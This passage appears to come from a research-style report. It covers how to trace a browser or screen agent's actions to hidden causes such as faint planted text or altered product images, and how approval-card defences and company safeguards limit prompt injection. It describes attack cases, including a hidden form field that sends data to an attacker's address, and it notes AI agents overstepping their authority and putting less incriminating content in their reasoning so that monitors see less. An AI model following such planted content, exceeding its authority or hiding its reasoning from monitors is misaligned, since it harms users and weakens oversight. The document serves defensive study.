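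If the model's provider doesn't supply probabilities, the investigator has to estimate them by repeating each replay and counting how often the action occurs. With 20 replays for each of 100 regions, that takes 2,000 runs, and the estimates are still rough. An action with a true probability of 0.90 will occur 15 times or fewer out of 20 in about 4 percent of tests, so about four irrelevant regions in 100 would seem to matter by chance. The investigator would have to test those again.

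Repeated halving is much cheaper. The investigator replaces one half of the image and then the other, keeps the half that affects the action, and splits it again. Seven rounds are enough to narrow 100 regions down to one, so the search takes

7 rounds × 2 halves × 20 replays = 280 runs

This search assumes a single cause. If A is on the left of the page and B is on the right, replacing either half barely changes the action, and the search fails in the first round. Testing every pair of regions would find A and B, but 100 regions form 4,950 pairs, which would take 99,000 runs. Halving also removes much of the page at once. The agent can't click on a cable that the investigator has covered, so the search may lead to the product instead of the text that promoted it.

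*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) introduced EAGLE, a search method that builds a set of important image regions by adding the most useful one at each step. It might overlook two regions that matter only together.

All of these replays can use the stored input for one step, without the original website. Finding out what the agent would have done afterwards is harder, because a different action leads to a different page. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the step that caused an agent's failure and tries to repair it. The tool can rerun programming and maths tasks, but for browsing tasks a language model estimates how the altered run would have ended. Aghzal and colleagues found that their original and altered runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

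### What should replace the missing pixels?

An investigator who removes part of an image has to fill the gap, because the model's input still requires pixels there. A black rectangle may make the agent act as if the page hasn't loaded properly. Blur looks more natural, but it can garble a price or leave large faint letters readable. Filling the area with the background colour works well for an empty strip of page but badly for a product photo.

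Suppose an agent chooses a cable with probability 0.90, and the investigator tries three replacements for its photo:

| Replacement | Probability of choosing the cable |
|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 0.35 |
| Blurred copy | 0.82 |
| Another ordinary photo of the same cable | 0.89 |

The result with the black rectangle would, on its own, suggest that something in the photo caused the choice, but the other results suggest that this agent just avoids products without a picture. The investigator could check by covering a different product's photo with a black rectangle.

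*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) warns that large masks and unnatural replacements can account for most of the measured change, so its tests replace no more than 30 percent of the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses blurred copies of the selected regions.

### Replay as a defence against planted instructions

Some defences replay a step before allowing the action. *MELON* (2025) replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt and runs the agent again on the same external content. If the agent still tries to send money, for example, the instruction probably came from that content. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes up to four versions of each replay, with the user's request either original or masked and the external content either original or sanitized. It repeats these versions without letting any action take effect.

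CausalArmor removes the user's request and each piece of external content in turn, and calculates Δ for each, divided by the length of the action's text. It intervenes if any piece of content supports the action more than the request does. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated shop assistant running on Gemini 3 Pro, with an attacker who could read the conversation and adapt. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.9 to 3.7 percent. Without an attack, the assistant's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6 to 71.0 percent, and the assistant took 38 percent longer.

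*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead weakens the external content. A language model rewrites it so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says a report should be sent. The agent then repeats the step with its earlier actions held fixed, and the defence blocks any proposed action that doesn't reappear in an equivalent form. None of four standard attacks succeeded against it on any of the four models tested, though it roughly doubled the text the models had to process. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6 percent of the time against an agent running on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 percent against other defences that had done well in the standard tests.

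CausalArmor and AttriGuard were tested only on text, and Kim and colleagues leave images to future work. Neither method transfers easily to screenshots. A screenshot-driven agent gets the position of every button from the screenshot, so removing it would make almost any click less likely, whether or not the page contained an attack. CausalArmor would need to compare regions within the image instead, and AttriGuard would need a way to make a picture less persuasive without hiding the information in it.

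Attributing a choice between two suitable cables would be difficult even in text. AttriGuard's replay might pick the $11.99 cable where the original run picked the $12.49 one. When the details of an action differ like this, a language model judges whether the original action still fits the user's task, and buying either cable would fit it.

CausalArmor also depends on a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, to calculate the probabilities it needs, because closed models seldom provide them. Kim and colleagues found that open models with more than 12 billion parameters gave almost perfect protection to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) similarly uses an open model to explain a closed model's answers to written questions.

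Running attribution on a substitute model works for text because different models tend to respond to the same sentence in similar ways. But small pixel changes often affect one model and not another, so attribution on a substitute might show no influence from the photo that caused the agent's choice.

### Gradients and attention

An investigator who has the model's weights can compute gradients instead of covering parts of the image. The gradient ∂S/∂x measures how much the action's score S would change if a pixel value x changed slightly. One calculation produces a value for every pixel, and software can display the values as a heat map.

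A gradient can miss an important feature if the feature's effect has levelled off. Suppose x is the darkness of some text, from 0 to 1, and the score is 2x until it reaches its maximum of 1. Making fully dark text slightly lighter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the text would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients handles this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄ to the real one:

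IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the text gets full credit for the score. (Software estimates the integral by calculating the gradient at many points, which takes longer.)

Choosing a baseline raises the same problem as choosing replacement pixels in a replay. With a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for every black pixel, so black text gets no credit even if it caused the action. With a white baseline, the blank parts of a white page get exactly zero, and faint text among them can stand out. An investigator who doesn't know what is hidden might need to try both.

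Attention maps need less calculation because the model computes attention anyway. But attention shows where the model sends information, not whether that information decided the outcome. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) notes that a model's prediction may stay the same when someone masks a region with high attention. Some image tokens also receive attention whatever the picture shows. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that such tokens were nearly identical across images before the language model processed them.

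A model also has more than one attention map. *LaSM* (2025) plotted attention at every layer of a model processing a screen with a pop-up, and different layers focused on different regions. An investigator could pick a layer that seemed to confirm a suspicion. Attention maps may be more useful for finding the altered product pictures described earlier, which work by drawing attention, but a product the agent chose for good reasons may also receive a lot of attention.

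### Changing the model's internal numbers

Activation patching tests causes inside the model. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three runs. The researchers give the model a normal image, then repeat the run with noise added to the image tokens, and then repeat the noisy run with one internal component restored to its value from the normal run. The component's indirect effect is

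IE = D_restored − D_noisy

where D is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over a wrong one. If D is 4 in the normal run, 0 in the noisy run and 3 after restoring one component, that component recovers three quarters of what the noise destroyed.

An investigator could study a hidden cause by comparing the original screenshot with a copy in which one region has been replaced. This requires suspecting a region first. It is also slow because, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, each component needs another full run.

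Visual information may be spread across many image tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on images that conflicted with the models' general knowledge. Patching only the last token, as researchers often do with text models, didn't work. Patching every token changed 60 to 84 percent of answers from what the image showed to what the model expected. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2 percent, and patching only the image tokens reproduced most of the full effect.

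A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something people can recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses these features to detect adversarial images and reports strong results even on new kinds of image and attack. However, a perturbation detected this way may not have contributed to a particular click.

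Aghzal and colleagues tried several ways of reading and changing the internals of their text-only agent, which chose actions that weren't on the list of valid ones 32.6 percent of the time. A simple classifier could often predict this from the model's internal numbers before the agent had written anything. Shifting those numbers in the direction the classifier learned corrected 85 percent of the invalid actions and spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones. But the correction lost much of its effect when the researchers changed only the format of the list. Adjusting selected components fixed at most 8.9 percent of the invalid actions, and the main features from an existing sparse autoencoder seemed unrelated to the problem.

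### Do the heat maps depend on the model?

A heat map can look convincing without explaining anything. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this problem in image classifiers in two ways. The first test replaced a trained model's weights with random values, layer by layer, and checked whether its heat maps changed. The second compared the maps of a model trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a model trained on the correct labels. If a method explains what a model has learned, the maps should differ in both tests.

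Plain gradients and a related method called Grad-CAM passed the test, as their maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive parts of the gradient as it works back through the network, and its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp boundaries without using a model.

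Screenshots are full of sharp edges, so an attribution map that mostly traced edges would highlight the prices and buttons a reviewer expects to matter and show little over faint text.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results of the random-weight test depend on the task and images. On images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test.

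Even an attribution method that depends on the model may not reveal an unexpected cause. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to rely on a signal that had no real connection to the right answer. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. They confirmed that adding it to other images usually changed the model's answer, then tested whether four gradient-based methods highlighted the signal.

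For the tag, each heat map was scored on its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate, and scores above 0.75 are high. The ranges cover the four methods.

| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. With plain gradients on the dog photos, the match was better for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the background blur, the closest of the three signals to a hidden visual cause.

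The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw heat maps but had no warning about misleading signals gave the sound model a median of 4 and the defective one a median of 3. A warning didn't lower the defective model's score. Only one group clearly rejected the defective model, with a median of 2. That group had received a warning and a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that somebody has to think of beforehand.

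*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect signals nobody suspected.

Newer work on vision-language models usually tests a heat map by removing the regions it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. *Saliency-R1* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 images from each of three photo collections, and its maps matched or beat Grad-CAM, raw attention and several other methods. EAGLE also beat earlier methods on captions and questions about photos, though its lead was smaller on questions, where answers depend more on reasoning and general knowledge. These tests involve ordinary visible content, and their results depend on which pixels replace the removed regions.

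There is less evidence for agents that operate screens. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) used EAGLE's attributions to train the agent AgentCPM-GUI to rely on the correct part of the screen. It clicked correctly 89.23 percent of the time, the best result among the training methods compared. The researchers caution that a match between the attribution and the correct screen element doesn't show that the match caused the successful click.

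### Knowing where to look

If a heat map highlights an apparently blank part of the results page, the reviewer knows where to look but not what the model detected there. That may be enough for faint text, because the reviewer can increase the contrast in that area and read the words without checking enhanced views of the whole page.

An investigator learns very little just from seeing that attribution highlights a product photo, because a cable's photo should influence an agent that buys the cable. The investigator can learn more by replacing the photo with a copy that looks identical to people, such as one with light JPEG compression. If the agent chooses the cable in 85 of 100 replays with the original file and in 50 of 100 with the copy, something in the file that people can't see has affected the choice.

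The investigator would still need to compress the other products' photos for comparison, because compression can change an agent's choices even on an untampered page. If the agent's choice stays the same, the photo may still have been tampered with, since some perturbations survive compression.

Even when a test finds the part of the image that caused an action, the investigator still doesn't know which property of that part was responsible. Aghzal and colleagues, working with plain text, showed that the list of available actions influenced their agent's mistakes, but couldn't identify which property of the list was responsible. In a photo, the property may be a pattern that is useful to the model but has no name or meaning for people.

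## Can a person safely approve an action without seeing what caused it?

Finding the cause of an agent's action can require stored images, repeated runs and access to the model's weights, and someone who has to approve an order now doesn't have time for that. They can still check what the agent is about to buy, what it costs, who will receive the money, and whether the user asked for it. If the user asked for a cable and the agent is about to order $90 headphones, the reviewer can reject the order without knowing what caused the mistake.

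For this to work, the person needs a true description of the action before it takes effect.

### When the agent writes its own approval request

Suppose hidden text on the results page leads the agent to click "Add" beside the $9-a-month delivery plan. If the agent writes the approval request, it might ask, "Add the $11.99 cable to your cart?" The request matches the task, so the user approves it. The agent may just be describing what it mistakenly believes it is doing, without intending to deceive.

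Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, write an ordinary approval request as

σ = f(ℓ, m)

where σ is the description the person sees, ℓ is a label from the page and m is text from the model. An attacker who controls part of the page can influence both. They propose replacing this with

σ = g(θ(a), I)

where θ(a) stands for the true details of action a, such as its recipient and amount, and I is the instruction the user typed.

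The agent's decision to ask for approval is as vulnerable to hidden text as the wording of its request. If the model decides which actions are risky, hidden text may lead it to treat a payment as a routine click, and the user is never asked to approve it. A fixed rule that stops the agent before every payment avoids this, provided the software can recognise a payment without the model's help.

### A request built from the true action

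The Verifiable Action Card is an approval request for browser agents. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to submit a contact form with their name and a message. The form also contains an outside recipient, exfil@evil.com, that doesn't appear on the page. The agent fills in the visible boxes and clicks "Submit", as the user asked, and the message goes to the attacker. An approval request based on the button's label would show only "Submit".

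The card has five components, which the researchers number C1 to C5.

Provenance fencing (C1) marks everything from the page as untrusted data before the model reads it. This may make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but it doesn't help with the contact form, where the agent is already following the user's instructions.

The main safeguard here is the ground-truth action descriptor (C2). Just before the click, ordinary software finds the button's form in the DOM and reads where the form will send its data and what each field contains, including fields the page doesn't display. The software finds the outside address without using the label or the model.

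Next, the risk gate (C4) uses fixed rules to check whether the click would commit the user to something, such as by submitting a form. It then checks whether the user's instruction mentions the recipient and any amount. The user never mentioned exfil@evil.com, so the gate marks the action as elevated risk. It would do the same if the user had asked only for a summary of reviews and the agent tried to submit a form.

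The card (C3) appears in the browser's own interface, outside the web page, so the page can't cover it, restyle it or add reassuring text. It shows the recipient and a warning, with "Deny" as the default. The user sees an unfamiliar address and refuses.

If the user approves, the software records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the data leaving the browser (execution binding, C5). If the page has changed either one, the software stops the action and shows the card again.

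### Results with simulated users

Irshad and colleagues built 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. They compared four ways of handling approval:

| Approval method | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Request based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
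| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The card didn't block any legitimate tasks. Agents completed almost as many with it as without any approval step, so the agents themselves probably caused most of the failures. An approval request based on the page's label barely helped. In one scenario, a button labelled "Save draft" transferred 5,000 to a stranger's account, and the simulated user approved it every time.

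The paper gives two ranges for attack success without the card, 68 to 100 percent and 80 to 100 percent. The first covers every model tested, and the second is correct only if it excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rate was 68 percent. The paper counts that model among its five open-weight models, although Google has not released its weights. A separate small run used GPT-4.1, which is also closed. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b were tested on the full set of scenarios. The 100 percent comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which has only seven trials in the results.

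A program stood in for the user, denying every action marked as elevated risk and approving the rest, so no real person saw a card. The 0 percent therefore measures how well the card's rules and execution binding caught these attacks. A browser that automatically blocked every marked action would have scored the same.

Real people would probably do worse. With the card in place, agents still reached the harmful action in 76 percent of attack trials. If users approved a quarter of those actions without reading the card, up to 19 percent of attacks would succeed (0.76 × 0.25).

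The sample is also small enough that the test could have missed some failures. If the main comparison's 293 trials were spread evenly over the four methods and 24 scenarios, about 40 were attacks against the card. Zero successes in 40 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent.

Under the published rules, the gate would mark both cable orders as elevated risk. It looks for the amount in the user's instruction, but the user said "under $15", so neither $11.99 nor $12.49 appears in it. The test had no false blocks, but in its legitimate payment the user had authorised the exact sum, $20. The result may not hold for tasks in which the agent finds the price. A developer could have the rule check that the amount is below $15, and then both cables would pass.

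### Beyond the web page

The agent in these tests worked from a list of page elements, and Irshad and colleagues leave image-based agents to future work. In a browser, extending the method to those agents may take a fairly small change, because software can look up which element lies under the coordinates of a click and read its form in the same way. Faint text in the screenshot might change where the agent clicks, but it wouldn't change what the software finds in the form.

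Even there, the form may not contain all the information the reviewer needs. A shop's checkout form might hold only an order number, with the product and price stored on the shop's server. The card would then show where the data was going but not which cable the user was buying. The card also can't show what a website does with the data after receiving it.

A desktop or phone application usually has no DOM, so the developer needs another way to find out what the action will really do. The closest equivalent is the accessibility tree, which may identify the button under the click and the text in nearby boxes. But it has the gaps and errors described earlier, and it covers only the controls on the screen, which may not show who will receive a payment. The click check, which compares the target's appearance with known buttons, is also limited to what is on the screen.

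The operating system has better information about some actions. For example, it can identify the file a program is about to delete, regardless of the button's label. Irshad and colleagues describe a related system for coding agents that decodes the actual command and builds the approval request from it, but it prompted users too often. The operating system has much less information about a payment inside a banking app, which may appear only as encrypted data sent to the bank.

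For payments, the application or the bank would have to supply the payee and amount. Hardware wallets, small devices that authorise cryptocurrency payments, already show the transaction on their own display, so a compromised computer can't misdescribe it. The approval also has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on a separate device, because an agent that can tap anything on a phone might also tap "Approve".

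### What the companies do

OpenAI has relied heavily on training its agents to ask for confirmation. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considers an underestimate. For financial transactions, the rate was 100 percent. A feature called Watch Mode also paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation while the agent was using its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account. This keeps a person at the screen, but they still can't see text that is too faint.

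In another 2025 document, about the Operator agent, OpenAI describes a separate monitor that reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects something suspicious. Like the model judges described earlier, the monitor may detect text that the user can't see, or the image that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the monitor.

GPT-6 Astra's instructions include a confirmation policy on when to stop and ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without this policy on deliberately difficult workplace tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for Astra. The remaining 4.3 percent matters because the model itself decides whether to ask, and if it has misunderstood the task, it may not realise that it should.

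OpenAI has added checks by other models. In its coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and can block them before they run. According to OpenAI, a broader system monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, but it works asynchronously, so an alert may arrive after the agent has acted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less evidence.

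Google's Chrome browser combines fixed rules with decisions by models. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent must get the user's confirmation before it visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Hidden text can't override these checks. However, the agent "will try to pause" before purchases and messages, which leaves more of the decision to the model.

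Chrome also has a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page, so hidden text can't reach it directly. Google Cloud later described the same arrangement for Chrome's auto browse feature. The critic should reject an order for headphones when the user wanted a cable, but an order for either cable would match the user's goal. Parker doesn't report how often the critic catches attacks.

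Anthropic advises developers to ask for confirmation before each consequential action. It also tests the safeguards on its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker it built to try many known techniques and combine them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains in agent tests were in resisting planted instructions, including during computer and browser use. VentureBeat and The Decoder give figures from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, shown here with OpenAI's.

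| Model or agent | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 5% | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT agent | Stealing data already in the conversation, visual browser | 22% | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT agent | Making the agent fetch data and send it out, visual browser | 33% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
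| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's mixed test, 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's mixed test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies. Gray Swan, a security firm, tests coding and other tools as well as computer use, and the ChatGPT agent figures leave out the product's other defences. None of the figures separates instructions a person could read from those a person couldn't. The figures do suggest that newer models are much harder to hijack with written instructions. An altered product picture contains no instruction for the model to recognise and refuse, so training against written instructions may do little against it.

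In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to make a model err. An amending regulation that postponed these duties entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that buys cables probably falls outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants could fall under Annex III. Article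 14 doesn't specify what an approval request must show, though a request that repeats a manipulated agent's account would be a poor basis for oversight.

### Acceptable choices, small steps and frequent requests

Checking the consequence doesn't reveal a biased choice between the two cables, because even a perfect card would show the $12.49 one as a suitable product at its true price. The user overpays by 50 cents, and the $15 limit caps the possible loss. For one cable, that may be safe enough. But if the text changed 45,000 orders, buyers would together overpay by $22,500. A price limit also offers no protection when the agent is choosing between job applicants.

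A more precise instruction can make some of these choices checkable. If the user asks for the cheapest cable with at least 4.5 stars, the $12.49 cable is wrong, and software that reads the shop's listings can find the cheaper one. This works only for qualities that the user can specify in advance and the software can measure.

Harm can also build up from steps that each look harmless. Twelve orders of $14 all respect a $15 per-order limit but cost $168 in total. A card that checks each order separately would miss this, but a cap on total spending would catch it. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge other gaps where the agent submits nothing for the user to approve, such as when it leaks information just by opening an attacker's web address or gives the user a false summary of a manipulated page. Chrome partly addresses such leaks by restricting the agent to websites relevant to the task and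 limiting which addresses the model can make up.

Agents can exceed their authority during long sequences of tasks even without an attacker. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called Dots, on chains of related tasks in which the limits of the agent's authority often changed without the user saying so. Dots overstepped those limits in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 percent with ten, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. None of the violations was severe, and each action might have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that step.

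At 0.94 approval requests per legitimate task, a person who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would also receive about 19 requests a day. If one task in 1,000 involved an attack, that person would see roughly 940 harmless requests for each harmful one. Months of harmless requests could cause the approval fatigue described earlier.

The Verifiable Action Card is meant to limit this by requiring only a single tap when the recipient and amount match the instruction, and reserving the prominent warning for elevated risk. That helps only while warnings are rare, and if the gate flagged every price the agent found, a regular shopper would see the warning on nearly every order. If users set limits once, such as a monthly budget and a list of approved shops, software could automatically block anything outside them, leaving fewer requests to read.
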